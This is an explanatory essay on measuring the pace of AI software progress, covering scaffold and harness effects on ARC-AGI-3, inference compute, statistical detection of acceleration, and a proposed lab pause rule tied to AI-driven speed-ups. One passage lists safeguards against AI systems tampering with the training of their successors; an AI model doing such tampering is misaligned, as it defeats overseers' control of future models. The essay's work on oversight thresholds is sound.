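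A single gain of 10x doesn't show how fast post-training improves from year to year. Epoch AI's newsletter essay points out that companies publish too little about their post-training compute for anyone to work out a reliable trend. The talk *Takeoff speeds presentation at Anthropic* considers the case in which post-training gains combined are as important as better pretraining algorithms. Ho and colleagues put pretraining progress at roughly 3x a year, so in that case post-training would add another 3x, for a total of 9x a year, close to the essay's guess of 10x. The 3x for post-training is an assumption, and the total also assumes that the two kinds of gain don't overlap.

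According to its *Claude 4.1 System Card*, Anthropic requires a comprehensive safety assessment when a model has at least four times the effective compute of the last one assessed, or when six months' worth of fine-tuning and other methods of drawing out ability have accumulated. Under the same assumption of 3x a year, six months of such work amounts to only 1.7x and reaching 4x would take about 15 months, so the six-month rule is stricter. However, it cannot measure acceleration, because six months count the same whatever a lab achieves in them.

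Large single gains make the pace hard to judge over short periods. At the assumed 3x a year, a 10x improvement equals about two years of progress. If a lab achieved that within six months, its measured pace would be more than four times the usual rate, even if no similar gain followed. A series should therefore record each large improvement separately, so readers can see whether a faster pace comes from one discovery or many.

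### Running old and new versions in every combination

In a 2025 note, Forethought urged labs to include prompts, scaffolds, tools and fine-tuning in their regular measurements of progress. A lab can do this by keeping its old systems working and testing them alongside the new ones.

1. Save the old models, and for at least one base model save both the old and the new fine-tuned versions. Then a difference between the two versions comes from fine-tuning alone.
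2. Save the old scaffolds with their prompts, tools and settings. If a tool searches the web, freeze a copy of the pages, since newer pages might contain the answers.
3. Choose a set of tasks that no one uses for training, with some that the old systems can do and some that the new ones cannot.
4. Run every model in every scaffold, with the same limit on inference compute, and repeat the runs to reduce random error.
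5. Run several plain models of different sizes in one old scaffold, fit a curve of score against training compute, and use it to convert every result into a compute-equivalent gain.

Each later round reuses the earlier results. Three models and three scaffolds make nine combinations. If the lab adds one model and one scaffold, there are sixteen, but it only needs to run the seven new ones.

Suppose that a lab has improved both its scaffold and its fine-tuning over the past six months, and that the tests give these gains relative to the old system:

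| | Old scaffold | New scaffold |
|---|---|---|
| Old fine-tuning | 1x | 4x |
| New fine-tuning | 3x | 6x |

Someone who tested the new scaffold and the fine-tuning separately might multiply the gains and report 4 × 3 = 12x, twice the true combined gain of 6x. The new scaffold may already make the model do some of what fine-tuning teaches it, such as checking its own work. Fine-tuning gives a 3x gain in the old scaffold but only 6/4 = 1.5x in the new one. Likewise, the new scaffold gives a 4x gain with the old model but only 6/3 = 2x with the newly fine-tuned one.

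Multiplying separately measured gains can produce a false acceleration. Suppose a lab measured a combined gain of 6x (2.58 doublings) in the previous six months. If it multiplies separate gains to get 12x (3.58 doublings) for the current six months, its pace will seem to have risen by 39% although it hasn't changed. The lab therefore needs to compare the complete new system with the complete old one in every period and use that result to calculate the pace.

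The lab can divide the credit by averaging over the two possible orders. The scaffold's share is the square root of 4 × 2, or about 2.8x, and fine-tuning's share is the square root of 3 × 1.5, or about 2.1x. The shares multiply to 6x. Erdil and Besiroglu used the same idea to divide the improvement in image classifiers among algorithms, compute and data.

Published tests often add improvements in only one order. Davidson and colleagues cite the example of AlphaCode, DeepMind's system for programming contests. AlphaCode's developers started with a model that solved 6.7% of problems and added six enhancements one after another. The score was 12.4% after the fifth and 12.2% after the sixth, a method for choosing among candidate programs. The sixth appears useless in that sequence, but the test doesn't show whether it would have helped the original model.

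Davidson and colleagues suspect that combined gains usually fall well short of the product of the separate gains, but they found too few studies that tested enhancements both separately and together to confirm this. Combined gains can also exceed the product, because some enhancements work better on more capable models. Chain-of-thought prompting helps larger models more, and small versions of Toolformer had trouble learning to use their tools. A scaffold that barely helps an old model may greatly help a new one that can follow its instructions.

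Testing every few weeks gives a lab a steady record, but a single round can reveal only large changes. Suppose the lab uses 400 tasks, the systems solve about half of them, and ten times the training compute adds 15 points. The standard error of the difference between two independent scores is then about 3.5 points, equivalent to a 1.7-fold increase in training compute. If post-training gains are equivalent to tripling training compute each year, they add only 0.8 points in six weeks. The lab would need about 30,000 attempts per system to distinguish that gain from chance at the usual threshold of two standard errors. With 400 tasks, it could just detect a full year's gain of about 7 points. Testing both systems on the same tasks reduces the error, because hard tasks tend to be hard for both, but one round is still weak evidence of a change in pace.

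### One model, two harnesses

Results from 2026 show how much a model's score can depend on its scaffold. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of unfamiliar turn-based games in which an AI system has to work out the rules and goals without instructions. In September 2026, the ARC Prize Foundation, which runs the benchmark, tested OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra in two scaffolds, also called harnesses. In the standard harness, the model carries forward only the notes it chooses to keep. The provider adapter harness uses features that OpenAI designed to also preserve the model's private reasoning between requests and condense long conversations. ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reports best scores of 62.7% in the standard harness and 99.9% in the adapter.

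Those two scores come from different settings for how much the model reasons. The full results allow a comparison at equal settings.

| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider adapter | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximum | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| Extra high | 59.3% | 98.4% | 39.1 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
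| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

The adapter raises scores by about 36 to 80 points, so its benefit can't be summarized in a single number. Reasoning effort made a large difference in the standard harness but almost none with the adapter, where nearly every score is close to the ceiling. The ceiling also prevents a useful estimate of compute-equivalent gain, because a score of 99.9% could correspond to slightly more training compute than 98% or to vastly more.

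OpenAI had found a similar effect in July with an earlier model, GPT-5.6 Sol. ARC Prize's harness at the time discarded the model's private reasoning after every action and dropped the oldest messages when the history grew too long. In OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), Bigio and Sanders report that retaining the reasoning and summarising old messages instead raised the score on the public games from 13.3% to 38.3%. That 25-point gain is slightly larger than the gap in the official results between Sol, at 7.8%, and the leader in late July, at 30.2% according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026).

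OpenAI has a commercial interest in a setup that suits its own models, but its argument is sound. It trains its models to use their earlier reasoning, so a harness that discards that reasoning removes something they rely on. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3*, ARC Prize replied that a standard setup without provider-specific features keeps comparisons between models fair. Both approaches complicate measuring pace, because an old harness held fixed can hide the progress of newer models that work differently, while a harness that changes with each model mixes progress in the harness with progress in the model.

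The public discussion of Astra ran into the second problem. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many outlets, including TNW, compared Astra's 99.9% with the adapter to Sol's 7.8% with the standard harness, a difference of 92 points. When both models used the standard harness, the difference was 55 points, and the change of harness added the other 37. To complete the comparison, ARC Prize would need Sol's score with the adapter on the same games. OpenAI's 38.3% can't serve as that score because it comes from the public games, on which Sol also scored higher with the official harness.

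Some of the adapter's effect should not count as new software progress, because it comes from giving the model back its own earlier reasoning, which OpenAI's products already did. If a lab measured its baseline with the standard harness and its latest result with the adapter, part of the measured gain would be ability that the earlier test had failed to show.

### Extra inference compute

Using more computation on each answer can also be mistaken for software progress. AlphaCode writes many candidate programs and submits the most promising. A version with 300 million parameters that wrote a million candidates per problem did better than a version with 9 billion parameters that used the same methods but wrote only a thousand. Davidson and colleagues estimate that the larger version used about 100 times as much training compute, so the extra candidates improved performance more than a 100-fold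 increase in training compute did.

Reasoning models are harder to classify because they combine extra computation with a change in training. The two can be partly separated in Anthropic's Claude 3.7 Sonnet, because users can turn its extended thinking on or off. Epoch AI treated it as Claude 3.5 Sonnet with added reasoning training, compared both modes with the older model, and found that training and longer thinking contributed about equally. If the two multiply to a total gain of 10x, each is worth about 3.2x. Extended thinking made the model's outputs 10 to 20 times as long. Even without it, Claude 3.7 Sonnet wrote two to three times as much as its predecessor, so some of the gain credited to training may come from longer answers.

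A commenter on *Catch-up algorithmic progress might actually be 60 per year*, an essay on how quickly developers can match older models with less compute, objected to comparisons between reasoning models and older ones. If extra inference compute replaces training compute, a reasoning model may seem to need less computation only because the comparison leaves out what it uses to answer. The reply defending the essay was that new training methods are exactly what algorithmic progress means. Both points have merit, because teaching a model to benefit from long reasoning is software progress, while letting it reason for longer uses more compute.

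A lab can separate software gains from the effect of extra inference compute by testing every system at several inference budgets and comparing scores at equal budgets. The old system needs a sensible way to use the extra compute, such as answering each question many times and submitting the most common answer (majority voting). If a new scaffold uses 80 times as much compute as a single answer, the fair comparison is with about 80 answers from the old system. If the new scaffold still scores higher, the difference is a software gain at that budget.

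This control matters more when the budget is growing. As chips become cheaper, a lab may let its models work longer on each task by default. Scores would rise, and a measurement that ignored inference would show faster software progress even if the lab had changed nothing else.

The ARC-AGI-3 results do not have this problem, because the better setup got more out of both models with less computation. ARC Prize reports that on the games and effort levels where Astra succeeded in both harnesses, it used 49% fewer tokens in the adapter and finished about 3.7 times as fast. Sol's score tripled while its output fell to a sixth.

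### Gains that apply to only some tasks

The size of a gain also depends on the tasks used to measure it. Ouyang and colleagues at OpenAI produced InstructGPT by fine-tuning GPT-3 to follow instructions, using human demonstrations and ratings. Davidson and colleagues estimate a gain of more than 3,900x when the measure is how often people preferred its answers. The gain was above 130x on three standard language benchmarks, and there was none on many others. The highest figure is the least informative because the developers had trained the model to do well on that kind of rating.

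A very large estimated gain may only mean that a plain model's score barely improves with extra training compute, so almost any real improvement looks equivalent to an enormous increase in compute. Google's Minerva, a version of PaLM fine-tuned on scientific text that also uses majority voting, had an estimated gain of 1,200,000x on a set of competition mathematics problems and 12x on a broader science test. Davidson and colleagues consider some of these estimates implausibly high and suspect that the straight-line relation between score and the logarithm of compute doesn't hold in those cases.

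Reasoning models help on a wider range of tasks. Epoch AI found essentially no benefit on about a tenth of the benchmarks it examined, and an improvement of more than five percentage points on most of the others. The gains were large in competition mathematics but slight on tests of creative writing and of identifying where a photograph was taken. Ho and Berg think tasks with answers a computer can check are easier to train on. Such tasks are also easier to turn into benchmarks, so the average benchmark may overstate how much reasoning helps in ordinary work.

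Developers add to this bias when they tune their models for well-known benchmarks, as do researchers when they publish the comparisons that most favor their method. A lab can reduce the bias by fixing the tasks and their weights before it sees any results. It should include tasks that none of its teams are trying to improve, and average gains on a logarithmic scale so that one very large gain doesn't dominate the result.

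The measured gain still depends on how the tasks are weighted. If Toolformer's gains are 20x on facts, mathematics and dates, 7x on question answering and 1x on translation, their average on a logarithmic scale with equal weights is about 5.2x. The average falls to about 3.4x if translation makes up half of the test and the other two groups a quarter each. If a lab changed its tasks in this way between two measurements, its measured software gain would shrink by about a third without any change in the model or its tools.

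## A proposed alarm for faster progress and the time it needs to trigger, 2025

A lab with a consistent series of measurements must still decide how much faster progress has to get before it acts. Tom Davidson, lead author of the 2023 study of post-training enhancements, proposed a rule in a talk at Anthropic in September 2023 and developed it in Forethought's 2025 note on company policies. The rule is that a lab pauses development once AI has doubled the pace of the lab's software progress, unless the lab has strong protective measures. These include security that can keep out state hackers, safeguards against AI systems that tamper with the training of their successors, and an outside body that must approve high-stakes decisions.

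The rule is useful only if a lab can detect a doubling in the pace of progress early enough to respond, without repeatedly pausing for speed-ups that turn out to be luck.

### Three years of progress in 18 months

Davidson's danger threshold is AI that could make a lab's software progress three times as fast as it was in 2020–23. According to Forethought's note, a speed-up of this size would probably require AI that can automate more than 75% of AI research tasks. Davidson considers a lab whose training requirements used to halve every year. He compares a year at the tripled pace to going from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4 without extra training compute, but starting from a far more capable system. He thinks the pace could rise further soon afterwards.

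He therefore sets the alarm lower, at twice the old pace. It triggers when two conditions hold:

1. The lab makes three years' worth of software progress, at the 2020–23 pace, in 18 months or less.
2. AI is plausibly the cause.

If compute requirements used to halve every year, three years' worth of progress is three halvings, or an eightfold reduction. The lab takes a reading every two months and includes post-training gains. Davidson chose three years' worth so that a lucky stretch would be less likely to trigger the alarm. He expects the cause of faster progress to be fairly obvious to people inside the lab, and suggests controlled trials and staff surveys to resolve doubts and let outsiders check the judgment. If progress meets the first condition but the cause is unclear, the lab should still pause while it investigates.

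The alarm can also trigger sooner, after one year's worth of progress in six months, if AI is highly likely to be the cause. For the same lab, that is one halving in half the usual time.

Both rules take time to trigger even if the lab measures perfectly, because the window still contains months at the old pace. If the pace jumps to *k* times the old one and stays there, the 18-month rule triggers after 18/(*k* − 1) months, when its window holds three years' worth of progress at the old pace. The six-month rule triggers after 6/(*k* − 1) months.

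| New pace | Delay of the 18-month rule | Progress made during that delay, in months at the old pace | Delay of the six-month rule |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2x | 18 months | 36 | 6 months |
| 3x | 9 months | 27 | 3 months |
| 4x | 6 months | 24 | 2 months |
| 8x | 2.6 months | 21 | 0.9 months |

The wait for the next reading can add as much as two months. A lab whose pace jumped straight to 3x would therefore spend at least nine months at the danger threshold before the 18-month rule triggered.

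The rule does better if the pace rises gradually. If the pace climbs steadily from 1x to 3x over two years, it passes 2x after 12 months. The six-month rule triggers after 15 months, when the pace is 2.25x, and the 18-month rule after 21 months, when it is 2.75x, so both trigger before the pace reaches the threshold. If the same climb takes one year and the pace then stays at 3x, the six-month rule triggers three months before the pace reaches the threshold, and the 18-month rule triggers three months after.

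### Errors in the readings

Readings contain errors, which the lab could mistake for a change of pace. The illustrative calculations in this and the next two parts assume error sizes and a lab whose compute requirements for a fixed result halved every 12 months before any acceleration. On a natural logarithmic scale, that is a fall of ln 2, or 0.69, a year. At double the pace, the fall is 1.39 a year, so the lab needs to detect a difference of 0.69 a year.

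Assume that each reading has an independent error with a standard deviation of 0.2 on this scale, or about 22% of the compute. A lab that misjudges the reducible loss by 1% makes an error of that size when the loss exponent is 0.05. The lab fits a straight line to its readings, and the slope is its estimate of the yearly rate. The standard error of the slope is

0.2 / √(sum of squared distances of the reading dates from their average, in years)

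Taking a reading every two months gives a lab four points after six months, with a standard error of 0.54, so a true doubling stands out by only 1.3 standard errors. After 12 months there are seven points and the standard error is 0.23. After 18 months there are ten points and the standard error is 0.13, so the doubling stands out by more than five standard errors. The standard error falls quickly because the lab is fitting the line to more readings over a longer period.

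If the errors were independent, the lab could reduce the standard error from 0.54 to about 0.26 by measuring more often, with weekly readings over six months. But a badly chosen setting that stays in the recipe for several months affects many readings in the same direction, and averaging doesn't remove the resulting error.

### Uneven progress

Research itself is also uneven. A lab may find little for months and then make several discoveries at once. If a year's progress varies at random with a standard deviation of 0.4 on the logarithmic scale, a lab that gains 2x in an average year would gain between about 1.3x and 3.0x in two years out of three. Over a window of *T* years, the standard deviation of total progress would be 0.4 × √*T*, so the yearly rate would have a standard error of 0.4/√*T*, however often the lab measures.

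| Window | Two-monthly readings | Standard error from reading errors | Standard error from uneven progress |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 months | 4 | 0.54 | 0.57 |
| 12 months | 7 | 0.23 | 0.40 |
| 18 months | 10 | 0.13 | 0.33 |

For windows of a year or more, uneven progress is the larger source of uncertainty. Even a lab with perfect measurements would need a window of about two years to have an 80% chance of detecting a doubling while limiting false alarms to 5%. Detecting a tripling would take about six months, because the increase is twice as large and the time needed is inversely proportional to the square of the increase.

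The same assumption gives the chance of a false alarm. In 18 months at the old pace, the lab expects progress of 1.04 on the logarithmic scale, with a standard deviation of 0.49. The alarm triggers at 2.08, which is 2.1 standard deviations higher, so luck alone would trigger it at about 2% of readings. In six months the lab expects progress of 0.35, with a standard deviation of 0.28. The six-month rule triggers at 0.69, so luck alone would trigger it at about 11% of readings. Reading errors at the start and end of the window raise these false-alarm rates to about 3% and 19%.

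Davidson's six-month rule compensates for its higher false-alarm rate by requiring stronger evidence that AI is the cause, which is a reasonable tradeoff if that evidence is sound. Once the pace has doubled and the whole window falls after the change, either rule triggers about half the time, because average progress then equals the trigger level. The following estimates treat uneven progress as the only source of error. If a lab initially thinks there is a 10% chance that AI has doubled its pace, an alarm from the 18-month rule should raise that to about 77%, and an alarm from the six-month rule only to 34%. If other evidence had already brought the chance to 50%, an alarm from the six-month rule would raise it to about 82%.

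Staff opinion may not be strong enough evidence for this purpose. METR (2026) notes that people in its early-2025 study overestimated AI's effect on their task times by 40 percentage points on average. Trials have also become harder to run. METR (2026) found that many developers declined to take part because they did not want to work without AI.

### Repeated looks and the cumulative-sum test

A lab that takes a reading every two months takes 18 readings in three years, and if the pace of progress hasn't changed, each one could trigger a false alarm. The readings are not independent, because their windows overlap. For the shorter rule, the chance of at least one false alarm in that time is therefore between 50%, the figure for six separate half-year windows, and 88%, the figure for 18 independent readings. For the 18-month rule, the corresponding bounds are about 3% and 26%.

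The lab could require stronger evidence at each look. To keep the total risk of a false alarm over 18 looks below 5%, it can allow each look a risk of 5%/18, or about 0.3%. The 18-month rule would then trigger at 2.3 times the old pace instead of 2 times. The six-month rule would trigger at 3.3 times, which is beyond the danger threshold.

Statisticians developed the cumulative-sum test in the 1950s for a similar problem in factories, where inspectors want to know as soon as possible that a machine has drifted. Instead of judging one fixed window, the lab keeps a running total. After each reading, it adds the progress since the last one, subtracts an allowance, and sets the total to zero if it has become negative:

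new total = max(0, old total + latest progress − allowance)

The allowance is halfway between the progress expected at the old pace and the progress expected at the faster pace the lab wants to detect. In this example, the lab makes about 0.17 halvings every two months at the old pace and 0.33 at double that pace, so the allowance is 0.25. The total keeps falling back toward zero at the old pace but tends to climb at the doubled pace. The alarm triggers when the total passes a level the lab set in advance, here 0.7.

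| Reading | Halvings since the last reading | Running total |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.1 | 0 |
| 2 | 0.5 | 0.25 |
| 3 | 0.2 | 0.20 |
| 4 | 0.5 | 0.45 |
| 5 | 0.4 | 0.60 |
| 6 | 0.4 | 0.75 (alarm) |

A higher alarm level means fewer false alarms but a longer detection delay. With the same uneven progress and perfect readings, the standard approximation gives these averages:

| Alarm level, in halvings | Time between false alarms | Delay if the pace doubles | Delay if the pace triples |
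|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 5 years | 12 months | about 6 months |
| 0.7 | 10 years | 16 months | 7 months |
| 0.9 | 20 years | 21 months | 9 months |

A lab willing to accept one false alarm per decade would need 16 months on average to detect a doubling, only slightly less than the 18 months in Davidson's rule. The delay comes mostly from the unevenness of research, which no statistical test can remove. Still, the cumulative sum lets a lab choose its false-alarm rate openly, and it detects larger changes sooner without a separate rule for each. But a single discovery worth one halving would raise the total from zero to 0.75 and trigger the alarm at once. The lab would then need its separate record of large improvements to see that only one discovery was responsible.

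### The NanoGPT speedrun as a test series

The assumed unevenness of 0.4 can be set against real data from the NanoGPT speedrun, the public contest to train a small language model on fixed hardware. Jordan (2024), in *Modded-NanoGPT*, lists each record with its date. Entrants must submit enough training runs to show, at the 1% significance level, that their average loss meets the target. Reading errors are therefore small, and most of the variation comes from progress itself. Here are the first eight months of the contest as a lab would see them with two-monthly readings:

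| Date | Best time | Halvings since the last reading |
|---|---|---|
| 28 May 2024 | 45 minutes | |
| 28 July 2024 | 31.4 minutes | 0.5 |
| 28 September 2024 | 31.4 minutes | 0 |
| 28 November 2024 | 4.66 minutes | 2.8 |
| 28 January 2025 | 2.93 minutes | 0.7 |

These four steps have a standard deviation of 1.2 halvings, about five times what the illustrative lab would see over two months. An observer who used the first four months as the baseline would have measured a more than tenfold acceleration in the next two months.

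That acceleration came from people applying known techniques. METR (2026) classified the 77 records set by March 2026 and found that contributors set the first 20 mostly by importing or adapting ideas as they caught up with frontier research. Only one of those 20, the Muon optimizer (a new method for updating the network during training), was an original invention. In November 2024, one contributor switched to FlexAttention, a newly released software library, and cut the record from 7.2 minutes to 5.03. For a lab that halves its training requirements once a year, a cut of that size equals six months of progress.

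Progress then nearly stopped. The record stayed near three minutes until July 2025, according to *How the NanoGPT Speedrun WR dropped by 20% in 3 months*, and then fell to 2 minutes 20 seconds within three months. One commenter on the post had thought the contest was saturated after its first 15-fold improvement. By March 2026 the record was about 1 minute 26 seconds. Records based on ideas that originated in the contest had also become more common, making up a third of those after the first 20.

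A lab's progress should be smoother than the speedrun's. The speedrun depends on a few dozen volunteers who work on it intermittently, and nobody set a record between early June and early October 2024. A lab has many teams working at once, so one team's discovery can offset another's quiet month. The speedrun also measures time rather than compute, although *Measuring the dark energy of AI progress* estimates that reductions in FLOP account for most of the time saved. The speedrun is best treated as an extreme case, but it shows that measured pace can jump tenfold with hardly any measurement error and no contribution from AI.

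The series also shows little about how AI has affected the pace since then. Between late 2025 and early 2026, the record history credited AI agents with a share in four records. One agent found that compiled code had been silently ignoring a setting, a bug that human contributors had missed for months. METR judged all four contributions shallow or moderate in depth, but it says the same of many recent human ones. Each record also has a human co-contributor, and the teams did not disclose how much compute the agents used or how often they failed. Such questions are hard to answer even in a contest where every change to the code is public, and a lab will probably find them harder.

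The contest also shows how a change in procedure can distort a series. After the 21st record, the organisers changed the timing rules and banned a setting that had shortened runs. When they retimed the same record, its time rose from 2.93 to 3.00 minutes. Having both times lets an analyst join the two parts of the series. Without them, the rule change would look like a small loss of progress in the middle of a plateau.

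### Choosing the baseline

The speedrun's latest pace can look like a large acceleration or a slowdown, depending on the comparison period. From about October 2025 to March 2026, the record time fell by 0.7 halvings, or roughly 1.7 a year. That is about three times the rate from February to October 2025, which includes the plateau, but little more than half the rate from May 2024 to October 2025, which includes the rush of autumn 2024.

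Longer baselines are hard to compare with the speedrun because they measure different things. METR cites analyses by Whitfill and Gundlach that put the growth in FLOP efficiency since OpenAI trained GPT-2 in 2019 at 1.6x to 1.7x a year. Willison (2026) quotes AI researcher Andrej Karpathy's calculation that the cost of training a model as good as GPT-2 fell from about $43,000 to $73 in seven years, or 2.5x a year. The speedrun has averaged about 6.5x a year since it began. Measured in halvings per year, that is twice as fast as Karpathy's figure and nearly four times as fast as the FLOP estimates. Neither ratio measures acceleration accurately, because the speedrun measures time on fixed hardware, while Karpathy's figure is in dollars and includes the benefit of better chips.

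Davidson's rule has the same sensitivity, because the amount of progress that triggers it depends on what the lab believes about 2020–23. The slides for his talk, *AI accelerating AI progress*, put the average gain from algorithms over the previous decade at about 2.5x a year, and the 2025 note uses 2x a year as its example. Three years' worth of progress is about 16x in the first case and 8x in the second. The range becomes much wider with Ho and colleagues' estimate for language models, a halving time of 8 months with an interval from 5 to 14:

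| Assumed halving time in 2020–23 | Reduction that triggers the 18-month rule | Reduction that triggers the six-month rule |
|---|---|---|
| 14 months | 6x | 1.8x |
| 12 months | 8x | 2x |
| 8 months | 23x | 2.8x |
| 5 months | 147x | 5.3x |

If a lab's requirements actually halved every 12 months but it adopted the published estimate of 8 months, its alarm would not trigger until requirements fell 23-fold in 18 months. That is three times the lab's old pace, which is the danger threshold. A lab that made the opposite mistake would pause when its pace had risen by a third.

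A lab can avoid this by retraining its own recipes from the baseline period and measuring them the same way as its current ones, though it may not have many old recipes. Anthropic, where Davidson first presented the rule, was founded in 2021, so its own record cannot cover the whole of 2020–23. A short baseline weakens any comparison, as Epoch AI found with an index built from the coding benchmark WeirdML V2. The index showed no acceleration, but it covered only about a year before reasoning models appeared, too little to detect a break reliably. With the unevenness assumed earlier, the standard error on a yearly rate of 0.69 is 0.2 for a four-year baseline and 0.4 for a one-year baseline. Measuring the lab's current pace more carefully does not reduce this uncertainty.

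The lab also has to decide whether to use a fixed or moving baseline. If it compares each year with the one before, it can miss a gradual acceleration. A pace that rises by 40% a year is almost twice the original after two years and 2.7 times after three, yet no year-on-year comparison shows a doubling. Comparing with a fixed baseline such as 2020–23 would show it, but the comparison becomes less reliable as the lab's staff, compute and training methods change. A fixed baseline is still better for an alarm, because the lab can investigate a speed-up that turns out to have an innocent cause, but may never notice one that a moving baseline hides.

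### Jumps too sudden for the alarm

Even a well-chosen baseline offers little protection if the pace jumps past 2x and 3x at once. Davidson thinks gradual acceleration is more likely but doesn't rule out a jump. Forethought's *How quick and big would a software intelligence explosion be* estimates that when a lab deploys AI that can fully automate AI research, software progress would at first be 2 to 32 times as fast as in 2020–24, with a median of 8.

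At 8x, the lab's progress would reach the level required by the 18-month rule after 2.6 months. If the jump came just after a reading, the lab would see this at its second reading, four months after the jump. By then it would have made 32 months' worth of progress at the old pace, a gain of about 6x in effective compute, assuming compute requirements had been halving every year. At 32x, the lab would have made more than five years' worth of progress by the first reading, two months after the jump, a gain of about 40x. Even with weekly measurements, the lab would learn of the danger only after it had deployed the system.

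Davidson therefore adds a test that a lab runs on each new model before wide deployment. The lab gives the model, say, ten AI research tasks to complete without help. It might then argue that a model that can't do five of them won't speed up research significantly. The test doesn't have to predict the size of the speed-up, as long as it's hard to imagine a model failing it and still tripling the pace of software progress. The lab must give the model the best scaffolds and tools available for a failure to be meaningful. The first version can use basic tasks, which the lab replaces with harder ones as models come close to passing.

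If a model passes the test, the lab pauses, or gives a small number of employees access and measures how much more they produce. If the lab then decides to go ahead, Davidson wants it to review the decision every month for six months, using the pace of software progress, and to prepare a new test that would make it stop. Monthly readings can detect a large jump in pace. With the reading errors and unevenness assumed earlier, two months at 8x would exceed the old pace by about 2.5 standard deviations. Two months at 3x would exceed it by only 0.7, and even six months by only 1.7, so a model that tripled the pace could produce no clear signal for most of the review period.

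The speedrun has since become a test of this kind. On one of its tracks, entrants may change only the optimizer and a few related settings, and they try to reach a target loss in the fewest training steps. In *Prime Intellect's Autonomous AI research for nanogpt speedrun* (2026), the AI infrastructure company reports letting two coding agents work on this track for two weeks. The agents made about 10,000 training runs, using about 14,000 hours of computing on H200 chips. Claude Opus 4.7 reached the target in 2,930 steps, compared with 2,990 for the best human entry. In a larger experiment, *Prime Intellect's Measuring Autonomous AI Research*, the company ran 18 models on the track 153 times, for up to eight days each.

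*Recursive's First Steps Toward Automated AI Research* (2026) claims record results for an automated system on three benchmarks, including training speed for small models. The system proposes ideas, runs the experiments and uses the results to choose what to try next.

Agents that can do this would pass a test made of basic research tasks, so the test can no longer rule out a sudden acceleration. Passing it is weak evidence that an acceleration is under way. The improvement from 2,990 steps to 2,930 is 2%, or 0.03 halvings, on a task with a clear numerical score and cheap, fast experiments. Under Davidson's procedure, a lab with such agents needs either harder tasks, including some with expensive experiments and less defined goals, or a trial of what a few of its researchers can do with the agents.

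## Capability indexes as a measure of pace, 2025 to 2026

Davidson's alarm depends on records and old models that only the lab has. Outsiders have to rely on the benchmark scores of released models. In 2025, researchers at Epoch AI and Google DeepMind combined these scores into a capability index, which places every model on one scale and lets outsiders follow the pace of progress for years. The index rises with both compute and better software, so outsiders need a further calculation to estimate how much software progress has sped up.

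### Why one benchmark is not enough

Benchmarks tend to saturate within one to three years, according to Epoch AI. The best models then score close to the maximum, so later improvements barely show. A harder benchmark usually replaces the old one, but the two sets of scores are not comparable. In an example from Second Thoughts' *Finally, A Way to Measure AI Progress; Everyone's Misreading It*, an observer in 2013 could have extrapolated speech recognition scores to 2015, but could not have used them to predict that reading comprehension would improve rapidly after 2016.

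A benchmark also distorts the pace while it is still in use. Suppose five successive models improve in equal steps and take two imaginary benchmarks, one easy and one hard:

| Model's ability | Score on the easy benchmark | Score on the hard benchmark |
|---|---|---|
| 1.0 | 50% | 1% |
| 1.5 | 82% | 5% |
| 2.0 | 95% | 18% |
| 2.5 | 99% | 50% |
| 3.0 | 99.8% | 82% |

Progress seems to stall on the easy benchmark and accelerate on the hard one, although ability rises at a constant rate. Detecting acceleration therefore requires knowing where each benchmark is on its curve.

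### Fitting abilities and difficulties together

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, estimated the abilities of models and the difficulties of benchmarks at the same time. The table above follows their equation:

score = σ(α × (*C* − *D*))

*C* is the model's ability, *D* is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is the benchmark's slope, which sets how sharply scores rise as ability passes difficulty. The function σ(*x*) = 1/(1 + e^(−*x*)) is an S-shaped curve that turns any number into a score between 0% and 100%. A model scores 50% when its ability equals the benchmark's difficulty. In the table, both benchmarks have a slope of 3, and their difficulties are 1 and 2.5.

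The data covered 179 models, 38 benchmarks and 1,324 scores, about a fifth of all possible model-benchmark pairs. Ho and colleagues fitted the abilities, difficulties and slopes to bring the predicted scores as close as possible to the actual ones. Two models that never took the same benchmark can still be compared if other models link their benchmarks. To keep these links strong, they left out models with scores on three benchmarks or fewer.

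The scores alone do not determine the scale, because adding the same number to every ability and difficulty leaves the predictions unchanged, as does doubling them all and halving every slope. Ho and colleagues therefore set the difficulty of WinoGrande, a test of everyday reasoning, to 0 and its slope to 1. On this scale, GPT-4 has an ability of 1.60 and GPT-5 has 2.65.

Epoch AI publishes a regularly updated version with an easier-to-read scale, the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI). According to the launch announcement, *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)*, the index draws on nearly 40 benchmarks. The scale is defined by giving Claude 3.5 Sonnet 130 points and GPT-5 150. These two models are 0.84 units apart in the original study, so one of its units equals about 24 ECI points.

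Abilities rose steadily over time, even though the equation contains neither dates nor compute and nothing in the fit forces them to. From 2023, the best available model improved by about 0.55 units a year (95% interval 0.45 to 0.67), or about 13 ECI points. When Ho and colleagues repeated the fit 100 times, leaving out some benchmarks at random, the median rate was 0.54 and 95% of the results fell between 0.43 and 0.64.

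They also checked whether companies had inflated the index by tuning their models for well-known tests. Models' estimated abilities were 0.12 units higher on benchmarks that large developers report than on those they do not. The difference equals less than three months of progress at the frontier's rate and was not statistically significant.

A single number cannot describe everything a model can do. Claude models did better than the index predicted on SWE-bench Verified, which tests software repair, and worse on GeoBench, which uses images. If companies shift their effort toward skills that the index weights heavily, the index will rise faster without a matching gain in other skills.

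The index also changes as Epoch AI adds benchmarks and refits it. Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) announced seven additions in July alone. In data to December 2025, Gemini 3 Pro led GPT-5.2 by 154.0 to 152.0, but in the September 2026 edition, GPT-5.2 led by 153.3 to 153.1. GPT-5.2's rise of 1.3 points equals about a month of progress at the frontier, so an observer should calculate the old and new pace from the same edition.

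### A simulated acceleration

Ho and colleagues tested how soon such an index could reveal a sudden speed-up. They simulated models whose abilities rose at a constant rate until a chosen date and then two, four or eight times as fast, while benchmark difficulty kept rising at the old pace. One set-up had 30 benchmarks and 600 models spread over ten years. They scored each model on a random quarter of the benchmarks and counted only scores between 5% and 95%.

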